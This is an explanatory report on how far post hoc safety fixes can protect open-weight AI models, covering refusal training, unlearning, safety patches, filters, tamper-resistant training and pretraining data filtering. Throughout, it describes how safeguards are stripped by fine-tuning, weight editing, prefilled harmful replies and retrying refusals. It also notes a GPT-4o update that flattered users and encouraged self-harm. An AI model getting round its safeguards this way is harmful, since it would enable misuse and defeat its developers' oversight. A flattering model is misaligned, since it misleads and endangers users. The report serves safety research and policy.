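# Relying on post hoc safety fixes for AI models with open weights

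## What open weights, post hoc fixes and assurance are

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights (its trained parameters) anyone can download, run and change. Developers usually add safeguards, which are measures meant to stop the model from giving harmful help, after the main training run. They sometimes also publish corrections after people have downloaded copies. Both are post hoc fixes. But anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards or choose not to install the corrections, and the developer cannot take the copy back. Researchers, companies and regulators disagree about how far to rely on these fixes. The disagreement matters more as open-weight models improve. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the best open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones.

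### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

Weights are the numbers that a neural network learns in training and uses to compute every answer, and they are stored in a file. The larger of the two models that OpenAI released in August 2025, gpt-oss-120b, has 116.8 billion parameters in a 60.8 GiB file, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). It fits on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller gpt-oss-20b runs on machines with as little as 16 gigabytes.

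Access to AI models ranges from closed to open. In the most closed case, only the developer can use the model. Other models are available through an app or a programming interface, and some interfaces also allow fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Models with open weights, such as Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1, are more open than these, and the most open releases also include the training data and code. Most models called "open source" are only open-weight.

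*Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI, uses "model" for the trained network with its weights and "system" for the model combined with an interface, data pipelines, safety filters and the setting it is used in. A developer that hosts its model runs a system, but when a developer publishes the weights, other people control the systems built around the model.

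The host can add many safeguards to that system. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes those a hypothetical host might use: refusal training, which is fine-tuning that teaches the model to decline harmful requests; identity checks on new accounts; classifiers that screen each request and reply; bans, and reports to the police in egregious cases; cash rewards for people who report ways around the defences; and daily retraining of the model and classifiers on newly discovered attacks. Only the refusal training is in the weights; the rest runs on the host's machines and isn't transferred with them.

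The host can also reverse an update. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version for everyone. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month and which OpenAI could not have rolled back in the same way. OpenAI said in its model card that, after release, attackers could fine-tune the models to get past refusals, and that it could neither add mitigations nor revoke access. It told businesses that some of them would have to build extra safeguards to match the protections around its hosted products.

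Open weights benefit developers and users. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending patient data to anyone, researchers can study the model's internals, and a small team can adapt it to a language that no large company serves.

### Where each fix acts

A post hoc fix can change a model's weights, the software around the model, or how people obtain it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* similarly groups safeguards into model-based, scaffolding-based and procedural ones.

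Refusal training acts inside the weights. So does unlearning, which is training meant to remove a capability or a body of knowledge from a finished model. Weight edits are narrower: a developer alters particular parameters, or fine-tunes the model on deliberate falsehoods, so that it holds a wrong belief about, say, a hazardous procedure. Casper and colleagues report that such edits still generalise unreliably and disturb neighbouring beliefs. They also conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model, which leaves the amount of work as the thing to argue about. (Pretraining data filtering, which leaves hazardous material out before the main training run, is not a post hoc fix.)

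External filters are separate programs that screen a model's inputs or outputs. A safety patch is a small post-release update that a user of the weights can apply to restore or improve safe behaviour, and Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLMs Like Software*, show in detail how one can work. A language model first turns a prompt $x$ into a sequence of vectors. The patch $P$ is a short run of extra vectors that the customer's software places in front of that sequence. The vendor trains $P$ while leaving the weights frozen, with the aim of bringing the next-word probabilities of the flawed model $M$ close to those of a safer reference model $M'$:

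$$P^* = \arg\min_{P}\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_{M'}(\cdot \mid x)\ \|\ \pi_{M}(\cdot \mid [P; x])\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is a model's next-word probabilities, $D$ is a set of representative prompts, and KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Since vendors often cannot see the reference model's probabilities, Arif and colleagues approximate the target in two stages, first training $P$ to imitate the safer model's answers and then training it to favour those answers over the original model's. For a Llama 2 model with seven billion parameters, the patch adds roughly 200,000 more, an increase of 0.003 per cent. In their toxicity tests, the patch lowered toxic output substantially, while a written instruction to be safe barely helped.

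The fix is optional because it leaves $M$ unchanged. A holder who leaves out $P$ has exactly the model that the vendor first shipped.

| Fix | Where it acts | Does it reach copies already downloaded? | Can the holder of a copy undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Weights | No; it is present only in copies released after the training | Yes, by further training |
| Unlearning | Weights | No; same as refusal training | Yes, by further training |
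| Weight edits | Weights | No; same as refusal training | Yes, by further training or editing |
| External filter | Software around the model | Only where the holder runs it | Yes, by switching it off |
| Safety patch | Small add-on to the model's input or weights | Only where the holder installs it | Yes, by leaving it out |
| Replacement release | A new set of weights | No; the holder has to fetch the new model | Yes, by keeping the old model or changing the new one |
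| Withdrawal from download sites | Distribution | No; it only hinders new downloads | There is nothing to undo, and the holder can upload the copy elsewhere |

### Fixes that people remove and fixes that people ignore

The "no" and "only where" entries in the table matter little for a fix made before release. That fix ships with the weights, so everyone who has a copy starts with it, and it fails when someone changes the model. Users have to get a post-release fix themselves, so it fails when they do nothing, which is how most people treat most updates to software they run themselves. Bengio and colleagues note that a host can roll out a fix to every user, whereas the developer of an open-weight model cannot guarantee that users will adopt one.

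The two failures affect different people. Refusal training still protects a hobbyist who runs an unmodified copy and has never heard of fine-tuning. A safety patch protects a conscientious company that follows the vendor's announcements, but not the hobbyist, who doesn't follow them. Neither does much to stop someone who wants harmful output, because that person will remove the refusal training and has no reason to install the patch.

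Pre-release and post-release fixes also call for different evidence. For a pre-release fix, we need to know how much effort it takes to remove. For a post-release fix, the missing evidence is how many copies carry it. This is hard to measure because, as Casper and colleagues point out, researchers struggle to track where open-weight models spread and how people use them. Arif and colleagues measured what a patch does once someone has applied it, in a setting where a vendor serves customers who want the repair. Their results are good evidence that patches can work, but they don't show how many copies would carry one. Fine-tuned copies add a further difficulty, because a vendor trains a patch against one fixed set of weights and fine-tuning changes them. The vendor would have to test the patch again on each popular derivative.

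External filters don't fit this division well. A developer can ship one on release day, which makes it a pre-release fix, but a business that writes its own software around the weights may never connect it. A filter can therefore fail in the ways that either kind of fix can.

Withdrawing a model with open weights only partly limits access to it. Bengio and colleagues judge that when a hosting site takes a model down, many casual malicious users face a significant barrier, but a motivated person can still find a copy that someone has stored or uploaded elsewhere. A legal order to recall the model would face the same problem. The UK AI Security Institute adds that a developer can make a bad model obsolete sooner by offering a safer one in its place.

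### The Stable Diffusion filter

Stability AI released the image generator Stable Diffusion to the public in 2022 with an early example of a safeguard separate from the weights. The announcement, *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, described a Safety Classifier "included by default in the overall software package" that removed generated images the user might not want. Stability AI added that users could readily adjust its parameters. The trade outlet ActuIA reported that users could also disable the classifier, and that people on the forum 4chan had used a leaked copy of the model before the public release, including to generate images of nudity.

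The filter was a sensible product feature for its announced purpose of sparing users images they did not want, but it gave no protection against users who did want them. Even a business willing to rely on it would have had trouble saying what it blocked. *DiffGuard* (2024), which proposes a rival filter, notes that the Stable Diffusion checker is openly available but has no documentation of the concepts it blocks.

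Stability AI then released version 2 of the model as a replacement, leaving out nude images. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes nude images and causes protests* describes the reaction. Emad Mostaque, who led the company, answered critics partly by pointing out that they could fine-tune such material back in. People who already had the first version did not need to, because they could keep using it. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. A filter outside the weights does not stop people who modify the weights and run the model without the filter.

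### Assurance and the four parts of a claim

Someone who relies on a fix needs assurance. NIST, the US standards agency, adapts its definition from an international standard and defines assurance as grounds for justified confidence that a claim holds or will hold. The UK government, in its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* of September 2025, uses the term more broadly for measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy a system is, and expects developers, deployers and outside firms all to take part. Either way, the claim must be specific enough for someone else to check. "The model is safe" is too vague. A usable claim about a safeguard specifies which harm it prevents, against which user or attacker, up to what effort, and for how long.

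Much of this is already standard advice. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* asks developers to state the requirement a safeguard must meet, ideally with the threat actors and assumptions, and to keep reassessing the safeguard after deployment. Clymer and colleagues go further and fill in all four parts for their imaginary host. The harm is large-scale damage of a given class, by one specified route, and the expected amount must stay below a threshold. The attacker is a novice, someone with little or no experience in the field and less than $30,000. To measure effort, the developer pays testers to get round the safeguards, records how many harmful requests they fulfil against the hours they spend, and uses a statistical model to estimate whether the time needed would deter a novice. The duration is the coming month.

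Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the month stands in for however long the host needs to notice a rising risk and correct it. The claim can cover a short period because the host can renew it by hardening a weak safeguard or, in an extreme case, restricting access. They limit the example to hosted assistants, presumably because corrections to an open-weight model will not reach the copies that pose the risk, even if its developer keeps testing and sees the risk rise. A comparable claim about open weights has to hold for as long as people keep usable copies.

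### One claim, three users

The sentence "the model refuses bioweapon requests" loosely identifies a harm but does not specify the other three parts. OpenAI's figures for gpt-oss show how much depends on those parts.

For an ordinary user with an unmodified copy, the sentence describes default behaviour. The model card's default tests have no separate bioweapons category. The closest category is requests for illicit and violent help, where gpt-oss-120b scored a perfect 1.000 for avoiding unsafe output on OpenAI's standard questions. On a harder set of long conversations that resemble real use, it scored 0.817 and gpt-oss-20b scored 0.744. So even with unmodified weights, "refuses" can mean practically always or about four times in five, depending on the test.

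Suppose a law firm fine-tunes the model to draft contracts. Casper and colleagues cite repeated findings that fine-tuning even on harmless material can bring out harmful behaviour in models that were fairly safe as released. OpenAI says that its results describe default performance unless noted otherwise. The safety claim may then be true of the model the firm downloaded but false of the one it is running, and the firm will not find out unless it repeats the tests. The firm would need a claim that covers its own situation, such as that the model still refuses harmful requests after a stated amount of ordinary fine-tuning.

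What a developer can claim about a model changes most when the user is a determined attacker. In a worst-case test, skilled testers remove a model's safeguards and try to raise its dangerous capability before evaluating it. OpenAI's test assumed an attacker with technical skill, strong training infrastructure, relevant data and a large computing budget. Its staff played the attacker and rewarded gpt-oss-120b for complying with unsafe requests. The claim that the model refuses is false against such an attacker, and OpenAI instead claimed that the altered model still fell short of the level its safety framework calls High for biological and chemical capability. That claim is about what the model can do once the refusals are gone, so refusal training does not support it. The claim also rests on the methods and data OpenAI had by August 2025, and someone who opens the same file in 2028 can use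 better ones.

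## The view that removable safeguards should count for nothing at release

Refusal training cannot support a safety claim about an attacker who will remove it. A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights might therefore leave refusals, and every other removable safeguard, out of the decision. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. Anyone who has the weights can modify them.
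2. Removing the safeguards is cheap.
3. The dangerous capability is still in the model once the safeguards are gone.
4. The developer can never take the weights back.

If all four hold, the risk of releasing the model is the risk of releasing it with no safeguards at all.

On this view, a weak safeguard would count for nothing, rather than for a little, because release is irreversible. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) says that a host's options for disrupting misuse, repairing safeguards and withdrawing the model are "lost permanently" on release. An attacker who can't remove a safeguard today can keep a copy of the model and wait for a better method.

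### Why refusals come off so easily

A language model writes by computing a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), choosing one, and repeating. Refusal training changes these probabilities to make "I cannot" a far more likely opening after a harmful request than the start of an answer. It can do this without removing the model's ability to write the rest of that answer.

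Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured where in a reply the change lies. They paired 330 harmful requests $x$ with harmful answers $y$. At each position $k$ in the answer, they compared the next-token probabilities of a safety-trained model with those of the base model it came from:

$$d_k = \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\ \|\ \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\right)$$

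Here $y_{<k}$ is the part of the answer before position $k$. The difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller for later ones. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

They also showed that the opening words of a reply strongly affect whether the rest is harmful. The base version of Llama 2 with seven billion parameters, which had no safety training, gave harmful output for 68.6 per cent of the requests. When the researchers made its replies begin with a stock refusal, the rate fell to between 2.1 and 16.4 per cent, depending on the wording. So a model without safety training can look fairly safe if its replies begin with a refusal. When the safety-trained models were given the beginning of a harmful answer to continue, they produced harmful content more than half the time, but they almost never did so when they wrote the reply from the start.

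The training process explains much of this, because it gives the model little practice at stopping a harmful reply partway through. People who write example replies don't write ones that begin by helping with a crime and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the developer scores the model's own replies, and a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening for the developer to penalise.

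Shallowness also makes fine-tuning attacks quick. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the safety-trained Llama 2 model on 100 harmful examples, and its rate of harmful output rose from 1.5 per cent to 87.9 per cent after six updates to the weights. The early tokens of its output changed most.

These models are old and small, but researchers still treat the finding as current. *ShallowDefend*, from October 2026, cites Qi and colleagues and treats it as established that current safety alignment is shallow. To deepen it, Qi and colleagues trained a model on replies that start harmfully and turn into refusals, which often made it more robust to some common attacks. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal state identifies a harmful answer more clearly as the answer goes on, and that inserting markers into the reply during generation makes this signal readable. A host could use the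 signal to stop the reply, but someone running a private copy could leave the check out. Deeper refusal training might be harder to remove, but the model would still contain the harmful knowledge.

### Measuring the capability underneath

FAR.AI, a research organisation that works on AI safety, has tried to measure what removal exposes. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, estimate a model's usable dangerous capability $E$ as

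$$E = A \times C$$

where $A$ is its accuracy on a test of hazardous knowledge and $C$ is the share of dangerous requests it complies with. The safety gap is $E$ after someone removes the safeguards minus $E$ before.

For example, a model that gets 70 per cent of the test right and complies with 5 per cent of dangerous requests scores 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.035. If removing the safeguards raises compliance to 95 per cent, the score becomes 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.665, which is 19 times higher, although the model has learned nothing new. The safety gap is the difference, 0.63.

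Dombrowski and colleagues measured accuracy with nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Models rarely refuse these questions because most are harmless, and the researchers scored the option to which the model assigned the highest probability, so a refusal could not lower the score. They measured compliance with 1,111 open-ended dangerous questions and an automated grader. They tested models from Meta's Llama 3 family and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, removing safeguards either by fine-tuning or by editing the weights directly, without training.

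The table gives their biology results for Llama 3 before and after fine-tuning on harmful examples. The last three columns are calculated from the published accuracy and compliance figures.

| Parameters | Accuracy before / after | Compliance before / after | $E$ before | $E$ after | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.57 / 0.57 | 0.02 / 0.58 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 3 billion | 0.66 / 0.67 | 0.03 / 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
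| 8 billion | 0.73 / 0.73 | 0.00 / 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 70 billion | 0.82 / 0.82 | 0.18 / 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| 405 billion | 0.85 / 0.85 | 0.03 / 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

Accuracy barely changes, which is good evidence that refusal training doesn't remove the knowledge. With safeguards on, the largest model scores about the same as the three-billion-parameter model, so a tester who saw only the protected versions would rate the two about equally harmless.

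Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the gap widens with model size. It does overall, but it is narrower at 70 billion parameters than at 8 billion, because the 70-billion-parameter model already complied with 18 per cent of the requests as released. In the Qwen family, much of the widening occurs because the smallest model had hardly any safeguard to remove. It complied with 74 per cent of the biology requests before anyone altered it, whereas the largest went from 21 to 92 per cent. A small gap can therefore mean a strong safeguard or practically none. $E$ after removal is more useful for a release decision, and in the Llama family it rises with each step up in model size.

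The team also measured accidental removal of safeguards. After they fine-tuned the 405-billion-parameter model on 1,000 harmless answers, many of them refusals, the model's compliance with dangerous biology requests rose from 3 to 77 per cent.

Removing safeguards can lower the quality of a model's answers. An automated judge typically rated fine-tuned models' answers to trivia questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse, though the loss shrank as models got larger. The direct edit caused almost no loss.

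I would not read too much into the absolute scores. A value of 0.68 is not the probability that the model helps someone build a weapon. The formula assumes that a model which does well on harmless multiple-choice questions is equally good at answering dangerous open-ended ones, and Dombrowski and colleagues accept that the formula may overstate the danger if that assumption is wrong. They tested only two model families, and neither had safeguards designed to resist fine-tuning.

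### How common removal has become

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access to AI, cites an early experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters for under $200 of computing. Removal has since become easier and cheaper. In May 2026 the Financial Times stripped the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. The Financial Times and Alice, an AI security company, also found that altered models answered requests about biological weapons, malware and child exploitation. The article includes no measure of whether the answers would have worked. Google called such removal a known technical challenge for all open models and said it evaluates its own before launch.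 Meta declined to comment.

Many people don't need to remove safeguards themselves, because someone else has already uploaded an altered copy. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a May 2026 NPR story on WXXI News, counted more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face that people had edited directly to remove refusals, up from about 600 in 2024. By October the site listed more than 8,000 under a common label for such models, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. The developer of one removal program told the Financial Times that people had used it to make over 3,500 models, which had been downloaded 13 million times. He also said he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

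Those last figures are his own claims. The counts of listings are more reliable, but they are a poor measure of how many people misuse the models. One model can appear many times in different versions, and some people want unrestricted models for legitimate work. NPR's interviewees mentioned security research and police simulations of terrorist attacks. The counts do show that once one skilled person removes a popular model's safeguards and shares the result, other people can use it without having that skill.

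### What people who accept the premises ask for

Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, stated the strong version of this view when he told CBS that the safeguards on open-weight models were "effectively meaningless". Others accept most of the premises but draw a narrower conclusion.

The UK AI Security Institute gives removable safeguards some credit. In 2025 it rated the available techniques, labelling the ratings as the best guesses of researchers on its safeguards team. The researchers judged curating the training data and audits in which testers have full access to the weights to be among the most important. They had less confidence in fine-tuning designed to resist tampering, which they said people could undo in minutes with dozens of examples. They thought filters and other external tools were still useful against accidents and unsophisticated misuse. They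 said that no current technique offers a hard guarantee, but that several in combination could meaningfully reduce risk. The Institute also calls testing after adversarial fine-tuning a crucial step for open-weight releases, and lists keeping high-risk systems closed as a strong defence.

Casper and colleagues write that none of the methods developers of closed models rely on gives reliable assurance for open-weight models, and that evaluators must test tampered models to assess the real risk. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise holds that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to include malicious fine-tuning, as OpenAI's test of gpt-oss did. But Casper and colleagues do not propose a general rule against release. They say that releasing some models openly might enable acute misuse even with safeguards, while keeping others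 closed might hinder science or concentrate power. They are also unsure how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones.

On 27 July 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on the company's website that open-weight models potentially carry more risk than closed ones, because guardrails and monitoring are hard to apply and released weights "cannot be withdrawn". A strong Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3, had just appeared, and Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies had signed a letter urging Washington not to restrict open weights, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported. Despite these risks, Amodei opposed a ban. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese open models would do nothing about misuse, because the people he worries about are unlikely to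 be legitimate American businesses.

He asked instead for mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. He thought this testing should be used to find out whether open models pose extra risk and whether developers can reduce it. He did not specify in the post whether testers would first remove the safeguards, but the premises above imply that they should for open weights.

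Amodei's critics point to his company's interests. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) cites David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, among those who fear that scrutiny of open weights could entrench the largest companies. Anthropic sells closed models and would gain if rules held back open rivals. That conflict of interest is a reason to examine carefully who designs the tests, but it doesn't affect whether anyone can recall a downloaded file.

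### Where the argument weakens

Closed models can have removable safeguards too. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that researchers have removed safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's own fine-tuning service, and argues that restricting open weights would not address this more basic problem. A host that sells fine-tuning therefore shouldn't rely on refusals alone. The objection is weaker against the argument that releasing weights can't be undone, since a host can close the service or ban the customer.

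It is also an exaggeration to say that anyone can remove the safeguards from the largest models. At one byte per parameter, the 405-billion-parameter Llama model takes about 405 gigabytes, more than five 80-gigabyte graphics processors can hold. Dombrowski and colleagues could not strip its safeguards with their standard software on a machine with eight such processors. They had to write a separate set-up to fine-tune it, and they never produced a good version by direct editing.

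But most of this cost comes from the size of the model. A version that never had safeguards would need the same processors, so the expense lowers the risk of release but is not a benefit of the safeguard. Only the extra effort of removing the safeguard counts in its favour, and one person can do that work and share the result with everyone else. The extra effort may be small even for a well-defended model. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, although they are unsure how hard it is to obtain suitable training data.

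Users can sometimes get past a model's safeguards without modifying its weights. When the UK AI Security Institute tested the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro on cyber tasks, the model occasionally refused, and the testers got past the refusals by trying again a few times. At the developer's advertised prices, a long simulated attack on a corporate network cost an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with roughly $85 with the closed Claude models also tested. Someone running a private, altered copy would face different costs.

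The step from the premises to the conclusion is weaker than the premises themselves. It treats every would-be misuser as someone who will get hold of an unprotected copy. Suppose only a share $q$ of them do. Then the average capability available to a misuser, using the illustrative scores from earlier, is

$$\bar{E} = (1-q) \times 0.035 + q \times 0.665$$

The average is about 0.10 when $q$ is 0.1 and about 0.60 when $q$ is 0.9. The safeguard counts for nothing only when $q$ is 1. Nobody has a good estimate of $q$. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists how well measures against misuse of open-weight models work in the real world as a key gap in the evidence.

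For scams, harassment and other harms that many people commit casually, $q$ may be well below 1, and refusals that stop the lazy majority are worth having. For a biological weapon, the average is the wrong measure because one capable group would be enough, and a group prepared to spend months on laboratory work will not be put off by spending ten minutes removing safeguards. So the view is strongest for rare, catastrophic misuse, which is also what its more careful proponents mostly write about.

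Irreversibility also matters more for some harms than for others. The UK AI Security Institute found that the open-weight models it tested in 2026 matched the cyber performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier, and described that lag as time for defenders to prepare. If defenders use the lag to fix the flaws a given model can find, the released copy becomes less dangerous over time. This is less likely with biological threats. Amodei argues that a capable model might quickly help someone weaponise a pandemic-level virus, while defending against such a virus takes years even in the best case.

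Finally, removing a safeguard cannot expose knowledge that the model never learned. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that models pretrained on data filtered to remove hazardous biology resisted up to 10,000 steps of adversarial fine-tuning. If that result holds for larger models, a developer deciding whether to release a model could reasonably give weight to the missing knowledge while still giving none to the refusals. The result may not hold everywhere. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found such filtering effective in open-weight protein models, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning.

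## The view that safeguards can be built to survive modification

Refusal training is easy to remove and leaves the dangerous capability in the model, but other kinds of training might do better. Researchers who take this view treat durability as an engineering problem and try to increase tamper resistance, which is how much tampering effort a safeguard can withstand before it fails. Tampering means changing a model's weights or internal workings in a way that weakens its safeguards.

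Safeguards don't have to be impossible to remove. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) assumes an attacker who has the weights but won't spend a significant fraction of the original training budget on altering them, because someone with that much computing power could train an unprotected model instead. A safeguard that took that much computing power to undo would protect as well as any safeguard could. Current safeguards take very little to undo, so there is plenty of room for improvement.

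Removing the safeguards has to be too much work for anyone who is both able to do it and willing to share the result, because one skilled group can give an altered model to everyone else.

Developers can make safeguards more difficult to remove by hardening a finished model, which is still a post hoc fix, or by never teaching the model the hazardous material.

### Hardening a model against a simulated attacker

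Tamirisa and colleagues published the best-known early hardening method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), in 2024. It starts from a finished model that already has an ordinary safeguard, such as unlearning. This safeguard doesn't need to be durable.

The hardening itself works on two levels. On the inner level, the training program plays the attacker and fine-tunes the protected model for 64 steps to bring the hazardous knowledge back. On the outer level, it measures how well the attack worked, then adjusts the weights from before the attack so that a similar attack would work less well. In the main experiments the program did this 750 times, drawing on several kinds of simulated attack. The objective is

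$$\min_{\theta}\ \lambda_{\text{TR}}\ \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \mathcal{A}}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(a(\theta);\ \mathcal{D}_{\text{TR}})\right] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta;\ \mathcal{D}_{\text{retain}})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights the developer will publish. $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of simulated attacks, $a$ is one attack drawn from it, and $a(\theta)$ is the model after that attack. $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over attacks. $\mathcal{D}_{\text{TR}}$ is a set of hazardous text, and the loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ is low when the attacked model still handles that text badly. $\mathcal{D}_{\text{retain}}$ is harmless text, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$ rises when the model loses general ability. The two $\lambda$ values set how much each loss counts. In the biology experiments, $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$ was 4 and $\lambda_{\text{retain}}$ was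 1.

TAR optimises how the model behaves after an attack has changed its weights from $\theta$ to $a(\theta)$. Ordinary unlearning normally optimises $\theta$ itself, which produces a model that does badly on hazardous questions at release.

Calculating exactly how a change in the original weights affects the result after a 64-step attack would require tracing the effect through every step, which may not be feasible. Tamirisa and colleagues instead treat the attack as a fixed shift added to the weights. They calculate the correction at the attacked weights and apply it to the original ones.

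For $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$, the researchers had more success training the attacked model towards high entropy, which means spreading its probability over many possible next words. The simulated attacks then failed from start to finish. When the researchers instead tried the more obvious choice of maximising the attacker's prediction error, the error rose sharply for the first few steps of an attack and then fell quickly, so the attacker lost very little time.

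$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$ is the ordinary prediction error on harmless text plus a penalty for changes in the model's internal activations (the intermediate values it computes) on that text.

The researchers then attacked a Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters in up to 26 ways. The attacks used 500 steps of fine-tuning by default. The table shows the percentage of four-option multiple-choice biology questions answered correctly, where guessing would score 25%. The last column, calculated from the others, shows the share of the suppressed accuracy that the attacks restored on average.

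| Defence | General knowledge | Hazardous biology before attack | Hazardous biology after attack | Suppressed accuracy restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 | n/a |
| Unlearning (RMU) | 65.8 | 31.2 | 64.9 | 86% |
| Unlearning (LLMU) | 65.5 | 29.9 | 61.3 | 77% |
| TAR | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 17% |

TAR's results were good evidence that hardening could have some effect. But TAR lowered general knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 percentage points across biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, a loss few developers would accept in a product. It also worked less consistently against some kinds of fine-tuning that differed from the simulated attacks.

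TAR helped less with refusals. After tampering, 63.9 per cent of harmful requests succeeded with TAR, compared with 72.5 per cent with ordinary refusal training, according to the results table (the running text gives 61.7 per cent for TAR). The model's conversation score fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. *Deep Ignorance* left TAR out of its comparisons, citing the resources it requires and independent tests in which it resisted fine-tuning poorly.

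### Why unlearned knowledge comes back

Representation noising, another method from 2024, trains a model so that its internal activations on harmful text look like random noise, without simulating an attacker. This should leave a later attacker with less usable information. In the comparison by Tamirisa and colleagues, 74.5 per cent of harmful requests succeeded after tampering with a model protected this way, about the same as for ordinary refusal training. The comparison is rough because the model trained with noising was a Llama 2 and the one with refusal training was a Llama 3.

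Unlearning methods also change how a model processes a subject. RMU, a common point of comparison, pushes the activations for hazardous text towards a random direction and tries to leave other activations unchanged. This works well before an attack, as the table shows, but the knowledge often returns after little retraining. Newer experiments have found the same. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) fine-tuned models that had unlearned medicine with RMU, and the models' error on medical text fell steeply almost at once. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested a method that instead trains a model to be maximally uncertain about the unwanted subject. Fine-tuning on about half a million tokens reversed most of the effect.

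One explanation, which *Deep Ignorance* takes from earlier research, is that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying capabilities and usually adds a thin "wrapper" over them, so further fine-tuning can quickly revive suppressed capabilities. This fits the finding that refusal training mostly alters the first few words of a reply. It would also explain why harmless fine-tuning can restore unlearned knowledge, since it doesn't have to teach the model anything about the subject.

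More recent hardening methods have the same problem. *Deep Ignorance* tested circuit breaking, which trains a model to send its activations on hazardous text in a direction unrelated to the original one. It also tested circuit breaking combined with latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's activations to provoke the unwanted behaviour and then trains the model against it. Latent adversarial training is similar to TAR, except that the simulated attacker changes activations instead of weights. Earlier benchmarking had rated circuit breaking the most tamper-resistant method available, but fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated text quickly made it ineffective.

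Unlearning seems to last longer if the developer discards the old weights. In a method from 2025, the developer makes a model unlearn a subject, then trains a fresh network to imitate its outputs. Rathi and Radford cite evidence that the result can match a model trained only on harmless data. *Deep Ignorance* points out that those experiments only covered models of up to 500 million parameters and attacks of up to 500 steps. The method also requires a new training run, so it loses much of the convenience of a post hoc fix.

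### Leaving the material out

*Deep Ignorance*, published in August 2025, is the main evidence for the second way of making safeguards harder to remove. Researchers from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Each model trained on 550 billion tokens, of which the last 50 billion came from instructive and specialist material. The models differed in how much hazardous biology the researchers had removed from their training text.

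The filter had two stages. The first flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a keyword list, which a language model had drawn up from 24,453 documents on the subject. More than 90 per cent of documents passed this check and needed no further review. A small text classifier could then examine the flagged documents and return the harmless ones. The researchers had trained it on 198,184 labelled documents to tell hazardous biology from ordinary biology and other writing. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing used to train a model.

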